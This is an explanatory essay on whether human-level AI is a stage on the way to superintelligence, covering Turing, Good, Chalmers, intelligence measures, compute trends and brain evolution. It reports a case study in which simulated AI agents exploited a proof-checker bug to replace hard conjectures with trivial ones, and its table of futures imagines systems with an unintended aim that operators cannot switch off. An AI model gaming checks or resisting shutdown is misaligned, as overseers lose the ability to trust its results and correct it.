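# Could human-level intelligence be a transitional stage in the development of intelligence?

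## What it would mean for human-level intelligence to be a stage

Human-level artificial intelligence, which many researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system far more capable than humans, including large groups of experts, at nearly all cognitive tasks. Calling human-level intelligence a transitional stage means expecting AGI to give way to ASI. This expectation is about as old as the electronic computer, and it now has a technical literature. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written for Google DeepMind, a company trying to build such systems, examines the routes from one to the other.

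### Three claims

People who call the human level a stage usually mean three things. The first is that someone could build minds far more capable than ours. The second is that AI would go from about the human level to far beyond it in months or a few years. The third is that humans would then be displaced, losing either control over what AI systems do or the roles they have now.

Intelligence can move quickly to far beyond the human level only if such levels are possible, so the claim about speed fails if the claim about room does. The three claims are otherwise logically independent, as some imagined futures show.

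| Room above? | Quick passage? | Humans displaced? | Imagined case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | No | AI levels off at about the ability of a competent professional. Hospitals and firms use it as a tool, and people go on setting the goals. |
| No | – | Yes | AI levels off at the same point, but a copy costs less per day than a sandwich. Employers stop hiring people, who lose their bargaining power along with their wages. |
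| Yes | No | No | AI takes sixty years to get from the human level to superintelligence. Engineers find and repair the faults in each generation of systems before they build the next. |
| Yes | No | Yes | AI takes the same sixty years. Ministries, banks and armies hand over one decision after another, each for good reasons, until nobody can take them back. |
| Yes | Yes | No | One laboratory's systems get from the human level to superintelligence in eight months. They accept correction throughout, and governments decide what to do with them. |
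| Yes | Yes | Yes | The same eight months pass, but the systems have acquired an aim that nobody intended, and their operators discover it too late to switch them off. |

How quickly AI passes through the human level affects whether people can keep control of it, but doesn't settle the matter. A slow passage leaves time to fix problems. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for general readers, describes a scenario in which some people stay smarter than the machines for fifty years after AI reaches the average human level. They use that time to test the systems repeatedly and build institutions for cooperation. But sixty years of careless delegation could leave humans as powerless as eight months of runaway progress. AI could also displace people without being smarter than they are, since cheap copies of an adequate worker might be enough.

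People could also keep control over AI without keeping their roles. If one laboratory's superintelligent systems stayed obedient, people might have full control over AI but hardly any paid work.

### Where the idea comes from

The three claims appeared together in a 1951 talk by the British mathematician Alan Turing. He argued that thinking machines would not take long to surpass human powers, because they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to each other. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he said. He pointed to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's Victorian satire about a nation that destroys its machines because it fears they will replace people.

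In another remark from the same year, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), Turing separated the claims. He suggested that machines might think more intelligently than people, but that people might still keep them subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even then, he thought, humanity should "feel greatly humbled".

Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added a stronger reason to expect speed: machines could design machines. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, held that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, and that such machines would design all later ones. The central passage, which the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, contains an argument in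 four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. The design of machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His conclusion addresses how much room there is above human intelligence and how quickly machines could advance beyond it, but leaves open whether they would displace people.

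The argument is sound enough as far as step 3. If people designed the machine and it surpasses them at design, it can presumably improve on their design. An explosion also requires each improvement to make the next one easy and quick enough to keep the process going. If each generation of machines improved on its predecessor by half as much as the previous generation did, the machines would keep getting better forever but never pass a fixed ceiling.

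Good's argument also starts above the human level, with a machine that already surpasses the cleverest person at everything. It therefore gives no reason to think that a machine as able as the median person, who cannot design computers, would start an intelligence explosion.

Researchers now call the loop in Good's argument recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. The term "intelligence explosion" now means a sharp acceleration of AI progress that results from this loop and compresses years of progress into months or less. In Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, Deni Ellis Béchard illustrates Good's idea with AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that played the board game Go against itself millions of times. Within days it made gains that would take a person a lifetime. It passed quickly through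 the human level in one domain, but this isn't quite Good's loop, because AlphaGo Zero didn't get better at designing Go programs. Genewein and colleagues note the same limit in its successor AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play while its underlying design stayed fixed.

Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this event the Singularity, a point beyond which existing models of the world stop working. He expected the change to be fast, and argued for this by analogy with humans and animals. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas humans can run through possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would open a comparable gap. He was also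 blunter than Good about displacement, arguing that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He added that if he was wrong, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate increasingly complex design work. Instead, according to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. That removes one reason for doubt, though it leaves open how much intelligence the extra computing power can produce.

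### Where the stage begins and ends

Estimating how long a transition takes requires knowing where it starts and ends. Good's machine only has to outperform every individual human. Genewein and colleagues set the start of the transition well below that level and the end well above it.

They use "AGI" to mean a system that performs at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence surpasses large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks in virtually all domains of human activity. They imagine tens of thousands of experts, about as many as in an entire research field or a large corporation, working together on a single problem for ten years with the technology and cultural artifacts of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better. Programs such as AlphaGo, which are superhuman in a single domain, do not qualify.

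The experts are limited to 2010 technology because, with better technology, they might spend their decade building a superintelligence and then let it solve the problem. In that case, no machine would be certain to beat them.

These two thresholds are far apart, and a system that matched human experts across a broad set of tasks without exceeding them would fall between the two. So the same transition could look quick by Good's threshold but slow to someone who waits for AI to outperform a whole research field.

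AI could also get from human level to superintelligence in two ways. Individual systems could become much cleverer, or people could run a great many systems that are no cleverer than a human. The upper mark is itself defined by a large amount of human work, that of 30,000 experts over ten years. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, would amount to superintelligence.

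Vinge called a human-equivalent mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity" and doubted that speed alone would get very far. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. How far many copies could get probably depends on which humans they resemble. A large, well-organised group of expert-level systems could plausibly do what a research field does, but it is much less clear that any number of median-level systems could. If quantity is enough, human-level intelligence could be a stage for AI as a whole even if no single system ever rose far above it.

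The upper boundary of the human-level stage could also be defined by human obsolescence, so that a system is superintelligent once humans can add nothing to its work. This definition compares the machine working alone with the machine working with human help, rather than with a group of experts. A system could outperform an entire field of medicine and still gain a little from a nurse who knows the patient, and that small gain would keep it from counting as superintelligent.

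The definition has a worse drawback for anyone who wants to keep the three claims separate, because it settles the question of displacement without evidence. If superintelligence means that people have nothing left to contribute, then its arrival displaces them from the work by definition.

### Why the human level is not a single point

People differ too much in ability for "human level" to be a single point. Almost every task has a human range, the span of performance from beginners and weak performers to the best human. A machine might enter this range decades before it surpasses the best human. The fifty years in *Superintelligence FAQ* are spent inside this range, with AI better than the average person but worse than the best.

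What people can do with tools also changes over time. Vinge remarked in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. Textbooks and education also raise human performance, which is why Genewein and colleagues define AGI by comparison with today's people and specify the year of the experts' equipment. Without such limits, AI could improve for decades and never surpass "humans", because humans would be using it.

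AI systems have uneven abilities, which researchers call jaggedness. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated the abilities of several AI systems along eight dimensions. The systems were strongest in language, social cognition and semantic memory (knowledge of facts and meanings). Their weakest abilities included planning actions, reasoning about means and ends, and object permanence (the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight). Some systems scored higher overall than others, but the order of strengths and weaknesses was largely the same in all of them. The study compared systems rather than tracking change over time, so it can't show that the gaps will last, but it suggests that a system can be better overall without having more even abilities.

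AI's weak spots are hard to see from outside. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes systems that are highly competent at some tasks and often wrong on similar ones. It cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. More resources do not always help. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) collects findings in which larger models did worse on certain benchmarks and extra reasoning steps lowered accuracy.

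Some of the gaps are very wide. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) puts graduate-level science questions among the tasks on which AI has passed human experts; OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.7% on them in December 2024. But robots still do household chores worse than people. Whether chores count against human-level AI depends on the definition. Genewein and colleagues consider only cognitive tasks and leave robotics aside.

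*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) partly attributes the unevenness to AI systems' lack of metacognition, the monitoring of one's own performance that lets a person notice a mistake and change course. In its example, a model kept failing at a chess endgame problem. The model could program at a superhuman level and had already loaded software that could check whether its proposed positions were legal, but it did not use the software to check them. A person with weaker skills might have recovered. If this diagnosis is right, people will often be wrong when they predict what an AI system can do from what it has already done.

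Uneven abilities change what passing through the human level would look like. Because current models are already superhuman in many respects, Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks. There may never be a system whose abilities all match an ordinary person's. The transition might then seem abrupt, since most abilities would have passed the human range before the last ones entered it. It might also be slow, because many kinds of work are only as good as their weakest step. An AI scientist that designed brilliant experiments but could not tell when one had gone wrong would still need a person to check them.

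## Theoretical arguments about minds above the human level

Nobody has built a mind far more capable than a human one, so the claim that such minds are possible has to rest partly on theory. Good's argument started from a machine that already surpasses every human. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers added the steps before and after that point. He set out the argument as premises and a conclusion, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to identify where the argument goes wrong.

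### From human-level AI to superintelligence

By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is roughly what others call AGI. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
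3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people or machines could go further but don't want to, or stop others from doing so.

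He supports premise 1 with two arguments. First, the brain seems to be a machine, a system of parts that obey physical laws, and people should eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster.

Several philosophers and scientists have denied that machines could think as people do. Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build artificial systems that use the same processes, because his argument does not require AI to be an ordinary computer. John Searle objects that a perfect emulation of a brain might still understand nothing. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a system that produced superintelligent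 outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood them.

Premise 2 depends on how people build the first AI. If they use what Chalmers calls an extendible method, which they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems, AI+ should follow. Biological reproduction already creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because people can't easily improve the process to produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain wouldn't be more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks much more promising, because people can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

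This premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010. Developers build the leading AI systems by machine learning, and Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. This is good evidence that the method is extendible up to the levels AI has reached so far, but weaker evidence about what happens beyond the human level, where developers have fewer human examples to train on.

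Premise 2 could still be false if humans are already about as intelligent as anything can be, but Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently hit an upper limit. Humans might instead be at a local peak, where every small change makes a mind worse even though more intelligent minds are possible. He finds this unlikely too, because minds can vary in an enormous number of ways, and because designers can jump to a quite different design, whereas evolution has to move in small steps.

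### The premise that carries the weight

Premise 3 is the hardest to defend. It relies on Good's loop, in which each machine designs a better one. For the loop to lead to superintelligence, increases in intelligence have to bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the argument's most crucial assumption.

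How far machine intelligence could rise depends on whether the gains from one generation to the next hold steady or shrink. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, then after 49 generations of improvement the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first one. But if the gains start at 10% and halve each time, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting point. The first gain is the same in both cases, so we couldn't tell which one we were in from seeing one generation of AI improve on its designers.

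Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. He replies that small differences in ability between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. His example is Turing, whose abilities led to a computer, whereas an average person's would have led to nothing of importance. This shows that ability mattered a great deal in one field at one time, but not how much 10% more ability would add once the easier discoveries had been made, which is what the proportionality thesis is about.

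If the thesis is false, machines that redesign each other will stall. More capable minds might still be possible, and people might build them in other ways, such as by adding computing power. So the thesis matters less for whether minds can exceed the human level than for how quickly they would do so, which researchers can study in more detail with mathematical models.

A related worry is that humans may be unable to start the process. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that machines below a critical level of complexity can only build machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build more complex ones, in a process that can become explosive. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose that a similar threshold applies to AI systems that improve themselves. They argue that to keep improving entirely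 on its own, a system must be able to simulate its own workings and modify an adequate description of itself. They find no evidence that current language models can do this completely, and report that most self-improvement loops soon level off. But this threshold applies to a machine working alone, so people and AI systems that test their designs in the real world could make progress without crossing it.

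AI's abilities are so uneven that "more intelligent" may not mean anything definite. Chalmers shows that his argument works without the word "intelligent". It requires only some ability that grows when systems use it to build their successors, such as programming, and other abilities that rise with it. He expects scientific ability to rise with programming ability more reliably than happiness would. If so, there could be an explosion in some abilities and hardly any change in others.

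### One scale for every mind

A complaint published by the IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, was that Chalmers refused in a talk to define AI, AI+ or AI++. His paper does define them, but by comparisons with people and mice, which leaves open how to measure the gap between two minds. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already proposed a general measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). After reviewing psychologists' definitions, they concluded that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

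$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. A human pressing buttons on a keyboard counts as one.
- $\mu$ is an environment, which gives the probability of each observation and reward that the agent could receive next.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
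- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's score, which adds up its expected rewards in all the environments and gives simpler ones more weight.

In one simple environment, an agent repeatedly guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. A more flexible agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess, and the score rewards this flexibility. Legg and Hutter point out that the chess champion Garry Kasparov would still be formidable if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue, the computer that beat him, would be useless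 until people reprogrammed it.

The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its description, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousand times less. Some such weighting is necessary because there are infinitely many environments, which can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter justify this one by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Almost anyone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

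Every agent gets a score between 0 and 1, so a person, a chess program and a superintelligence can all be placed on the same scale. An idealised agent called AIXI, which Hutter had described earlier, gets the highest possible score by definition. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and assigns higher probability to simpler ones. It updates these probabilities as observations come in, then picks the actions with the highest expected long-run reward. Another agent might do better in a particular environment, but none can have a higher weighted average across all of them.

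Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out its calculations. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls the measure "only asymptotically computable", so a practical test can only approximate a score. Programs can also approximate AIXI, and they get closer to it with more computing power. Since every human surely scores below the maximum, in principle some finite program scores higher than any human.

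We can infer very little from this about what people can build. The program might need more memory than the universe can hold. Genewein and colleagues note that the simplest approximations of AIXI need rapidly growing computing power for only steady gains in intelligence. They see some theoretical support for the current approach in AI, because training a large model to predict text resembles the prediction half of AIXI, and developers can add planning. They call these arguments incomplete and inconclusive.

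The weighting is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. When data are missing, several explanations may fit all the observations, and the simplest may be false. A different weighting would put a different agent at the top of the scale, but there would still be little reason to expect humans to be there.

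A more practical problem is that most computable environments don't interest anyone. A machine could score higher by getting better at abstract puzzles that never come up, without getting any better at medicine. The measure therefore shows that humans are not the upper limit of intelligence in general, but not how far machines could surpass humans at the things people care about.

### What digital minds gain, and what limits every mind

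Some reasons to expect AI to pass the human level are more concrete. A data centre can keep growing, unlike a brain, which has to fit inside a skull. Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital minds that increase with computing power. AI systems can take in information far faster than people can. Current language models, for example, can read several books in seconds. More computing power can also speed up their thinking or let them explore many possibilities in parallel. Their working memory could be far larger than a human's, and they can move to better hardware when it becomes available.

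The ability to be copied may be the most important advantage of digital minds. It takes decades to produce an experienced surgeon, and that experience is lost when the surgeon dies. The operators of a digital surgeon could copy the whole system, including its memories, start a thousand copies when they need them and pause them afterwards. If the copies are similar enough, they can also share what they learn directly, by averaging the adjustments that experience makes to their networks. People have to put what they know into words, which loses much of it.

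These are good reasons to think that an AI that reasoned as well as a person would exceed that person in other ways, but weaker reasons to expect deeper reasoning. Genewein and colleagues also mention the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's point that fast communication may have a drawback. Humans can take in and send out very little information compared with what they process internally, which forces them to form compact models of the world. A machine without that restriction might never need to form them. Biological brains may also be more energy-efficient, since analogue computation could in principle use less energy than digital.

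Other limits apply to any mind. No signal can travel faster than light, and erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the halting problem, which concerns whether a program will ever stop, show that no general method of proof or calculation can answer every question. But these limits apply to brains too, and Chalmers sees little reason to think that human thought is close to the physical ones.

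Computational complexity does not clearly rule out intelligence above the human level. Provably perfect chess would require searching more positions than any computer ever could, so even a superintelligence will not play it. But chess programs beat every human by using approximations that are good enough. Many hard problems may have such approximations, and according to Genewein and colleagues, there is often no way to know how good an approximation will be without finding it and running it.

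Ignorance and the pace of the physical world are likely to limit superintelligence more. Testing a drug meant to slow ageing takes years because the people taking it have to age. A better mind might choose the right drug at the first attempt and save decades of failed trials, but it would still have to wait for the result of that one. Measurements also have finite precision, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. So superintelligence might be far ahead of humans in mathematics but only modestly ahead in fields where a lack of data limits progress.

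### How much computing power there could be

Many of these advantages depend on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three trends. Hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar each year, investment in hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and algorithms need about a third as much computing power each year to reach the same performance. Together these give

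$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

which they round down to 10. Ten years of tenfold growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion. For every copy of an AI system that someone can run today, it would then be possible to run more copies than there are people.

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Another estimate they cite puts the improvement in algorithms at six-fold a year rather than three-fold. That raises the annual growth factor to 22.5 and growth over a decade to a factor of about 33 trillion, more than three thousand times the original answer.

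Of the three trends, growth in investment is the least likely to continue. At 2.5-fold growth a year, annual spending would be about 9,500 times higher after a decade. Even if it started at only $10 billion, it would reach about $95 trillion, nearly the world's current annual output. Growth has to slow well before then unless AI makes the world economy enormously larger.

Genewein and colleagues therefore also calculate what would happen if investment did not grow. Better hardware and algorithms alone would cut the cost of running a given AI workload about fourfold a year, or about a million-fold in ten years, so a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost a little under a thousand dollars. This estimate is easier to believe, although it too assumes a decade of steady progress. It also covers only the cost of what AI can already do, and whether more computing power produces new abilities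 is a separate question. If each new ability requires ten times as much computing power as the one before, even a ten-billion-fold increase would add only ten.

### Would many copies be enough?

Even if individual systems never got much beyond the human level, there could be a great many of them. A superintelligence has to outperform a group of, say, 30,000 experts working for ten years, which amounts to 300,000 years of work. Genewein and colleagues add that it should finish in a tenth of the time or less. Doing that much work in one year would take 300,000 expert-level copies at human speed, or 3,000 copies that think a hundred times faster. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, an organisation that can run 300 copies at human speed now could run 300,000 in three years.

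Not all work can be divided among copies of a mind. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, because each experiment depends on the result of the previous one, then no number of copies can finish the project more than ten times as fast as one copy could. Faster thinking shortens the thinking in that sequence, but not the weeks it takes a cell culture to grow.

Copies of an AI might be easier to organise than people. A chief executive can't talk to every employee, so large firms need layers of managers who summarise and sometimes distort what they pass on. An AI manager could talk to everyone at once. But human groups benefit from their members knowing different things, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether a group of near-identical systems would gain in the same way. If one copy of an AI doctor missed a diagnosis, the other copies probably would too.

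Groups can spread bad habits as well as knowledge. In a case study that Genewein and colleagues describe, AI agents at a simulated conference tried to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others soon adopted the trick. Some agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to punish the cheats.

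A large enough group of copies of an expert-level mind would probably count as superintelligent at work that can be divided into parts and checked, such as much of software engineering and mathematics. The case is weaker for problems whose solution depends on one person seeing them differently.

### Are humans already universal?

In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch argues that no mind could be superior to ours in kind, because people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. He draws on the theory of computation, in which a simple computer with enough time and memory can run any program that a more powerful one can. By this reasoning, minds could differ in speed and memory, but people can make up for a shortfall in either with technology. Deutsch holds that if another mind could grasp a truth that humans never could,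 that truth would have no real explanation.

Even if Deutsch is right, minds much more intelligent than ours may be possible. An old laptop is as universal as a supercomputer, but it is too slow to forecast tomorrow's weather in time. A mind that understood in an afternoon what takes a research field ten years would be superintelligent by Genewein and colleagues' definition, even if people could eventually follow everything it had done.

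Deutsch's view strengthens the argument from many copies. On this view, Vinge's dog could think for a thousand years without a human insight because it isn't a universal explainer, as humans are. A human-level system would also be a universal explainer if it had the same capacity, and enough fast copies of it could then in principle work out anything. His view also rules out a permanent barrier to human understanding, but this matters more for whether people could keep up with AI than for whether AI could get ahead.

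### Does intelligence depend on its situation?

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests of abstract reasoning, argues in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* that intelligence is always adapted to a particular body, environment and culture, and isn't something a brain has by itself. A human brain in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea, for example, would probably not survive for long. He adds that most of what people can do comes from tools, books and institutions that earlier generations left them, so a better brain alone wouldn't achieve much more. He also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems.

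The no free lunch theorem is a weaker argument than it seems, because it gives equal weight to every possible problem, including those in which past events don't help predict future ones. In a world with regularities, some methods do better than others on almost all the problems that matter. Legg and Hutter assume such regularities when they give more weight to simpler environments. Chollet could fairly reply that nobody has shown that their weighting matches our world.

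His point about culture is harder to answer, but it favours humans less than it might appear to. AI systems already learn a large part of human culture from their training text, and they can use the same software tools as people. A large population of copies could also build up a culture of its own. He seems right that a brilliant machine with no laboratory and no colleagues would soon run out of things it could discover by thinking. That would slow AI down and make it dependent on the rest of the world, but it doesn't imply that AI can't surpass the human level.

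### Could AI form concepts of its own?

Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of *From AGI to ASI*, has suggested a barrier that would stop AI much closer to the human level. Current systems learn mainly from text, in which people have already sorted the world into concepts such as force and cause. Lerchner hypothesizes that such systems can recombine these concepts but not discover fundamentally new ones, a limit that Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. They imagine a modern model trained on just as much text, but all of it from before Newton, and think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the concept of universal gravitation.

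The hypothesis develops from Lerchner's views on consciousness. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), he argues that a physical system computes only if someone who has experiences has first divided its continuous processes into meaningful symbols. *Computation Enables Action*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects his conclusion that AI can't be conscious, arguing that there is nothing magical about biological brains. But even if Lerchner is right about consciousness, a machine without experiences might still form useful new categories. Showing that it can't would require a separate argument about what machines can do, and the example of the pre-Newtonian model is meant to be part of that argument.

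A weakness of the example is that no single person who had read only pre-Newtonian books would have arrived at general relativity either. It took many people more than two centuries, with new mathematics and observations along the way. A fair test would compare the model with one person, or a society of models with a society of people, and let the models do experiments.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a fairer test, which is whether an AI system with the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. In 2025 he thought the answer was clearly no. Genewein and colleagues likewise suggest that AI's creative achievements so far have mostly been within domains that humans defined. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol surprised experts, but humans had invented the game it was playing.

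Exploration of this kind can still achieve a lot. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent AI results includes a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and almost a thousand previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Linux operating system. Mathematicians and engineers already had the concepts these results required. If much remains to be found with existing concepts, AI could get far ahead of people before the barrier made much difference.

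If the barrier is real and new concepts become essential, Genewein and colleagues expect AI would have to form them from raw sensory data and check them against the physical world. Progress would then depend on how quickly AI could run experiments. Individual systems might stay near the human level for a long time, while large groups of them moved beyond it.

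## Evidence from evolution and the history of human intelligence

Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently hit an upper limit on intelligence. If it had, human brains might show signs of it, such as a design that would stop working if they were any bigger. Biologists can look for such signs by comparing our brains with those of other animals. Anthropologists can ask how much of what humans achieve comes from their brains.

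### A scaled-up primate brain

Brain size is an unreliable guide to intelligence across species. Elephants and whales have larger brains than people. Adjusting for body size puts humans first, with a brain about seven times as large as expected for a mammal of our weight. However, *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that capuchin monkeys score higher than gorillas on this measure, even though gorillas seem to be more able.

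The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons instead. She dissolves brain tissue into a liquid of loose cell nuclei, stains the ones from neurons and counts a sample. Larger rodent brains have larger neurons, whereas primate neurons stay about the same size, so a large primate brain holds far more neurons than a rodent brain of the same size would. A human brain holds about ten times as many, according to her paper *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*.

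The human brain is about what one would expect for a primate, though. In *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues report that it fits every scaling rule they have found for primates and is remarkable only for its number of neurons. It has about 90 billion, which *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts at roughly three times the number in a gorilla or an orangutan.

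The location of the neurons also matters. In *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. That leaves about six billion for the rest of the brain. The human cerebral cortex alone, which is heavily involved in reasoning, has about 16 billion, and *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex* (2026) calls this the highest number on record for a mammal. That record is doubtful, because Heidi Mortensen and colleagues (2014), using a different counting method, estimated that a long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex. If they are right, the number of cortical neurons can't fully explain what humans can do.

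Nothing in these counts suggests that the primate trend has to stop at humans. But they don't show what a primate with 200 billion neurons could do, or whether it could survive.

### Why brains stopped growing

Herculano-Houzel found that a neuron uses about the same amount of energy in every species she compared, so an animal with more neurons needs more food. This explains how the human brain can use 20% of a person's energy while making up 2% of their weight. The share is much higher in children, at about 87% of resting energy in a newborn and 44% at age five. An adult with three times as many neurons in their brain and an otherwise unchanged body would need about 40% more food. A forager who needed that much food might starve, although someone living near a supermarket could get it easily.

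Herculano-Houzel and Karina Fonseca-Azevedo argue that other apes can't find enough food in a day to support many more neurons, and that human ancestors escaped this limit by cooking. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (2016) accepts that diet limits the brain an animal can have but disputes the role of cooking. It argues that the model behind the claim drew on primates that eat mostly plants and left out the extra meat and fat in early human diets.

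A baby's head also has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Some anthropologists think the pelvis matters less than it seems, and that birth happens when the fetus needs more energy than its mother can supply. If they are right, energy also partly limits how large the brain can grow before birth.

Larger brains are also harder to coordinate. A signal that travels along a nerve fibre at 10 metres per second takes 15 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Thicker fibres carry signals faster, but they take up more room and push everything else further apart.

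Energy use and signal delay also limit machines, but machines can grow much further than brains before either limit stops them. The size of the birth canal does not limit them at all. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. Light in an optical fibre travels about 3,000 kilometres in 15 milliseconds, so a machine as wide as a continent could have the same end-to-end delay as a human head.

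Natural selection can also stop favoring greater intelligence even when greater intelligence is possible. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that extra intelligence can slow an animal's maturation, and that animals that die young have little time to benefit from an ability to learn. Our ancestors' brains probably stopped growing when slightly more intelligence no longer led to more surviving offspring. That limit depended on the conditions of apes on the savannah, and in other circumstances the benefits of a much larger mind could outweigh its drawbacks.

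### Better brains or more culture

Humans have about three times as many neurons as other great apes but have achieved vastly more. One explanation is that a human brain is much better at thinking than an ape's. The other is that humans learn from each other so well that knowledge builds up over generations, until people can do things that none of them could have worked out alone.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich defends the second explanation in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. He cites European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior and tried to live on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate. The Yandruwandha prepared it in a way that removes most of a substance that destroys vitamin B1. Burke and Wills did not, and they died despite eating plenty of it. Their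 brains were as good as anyone's, but they lacked a recipe that had taken generations to develop.

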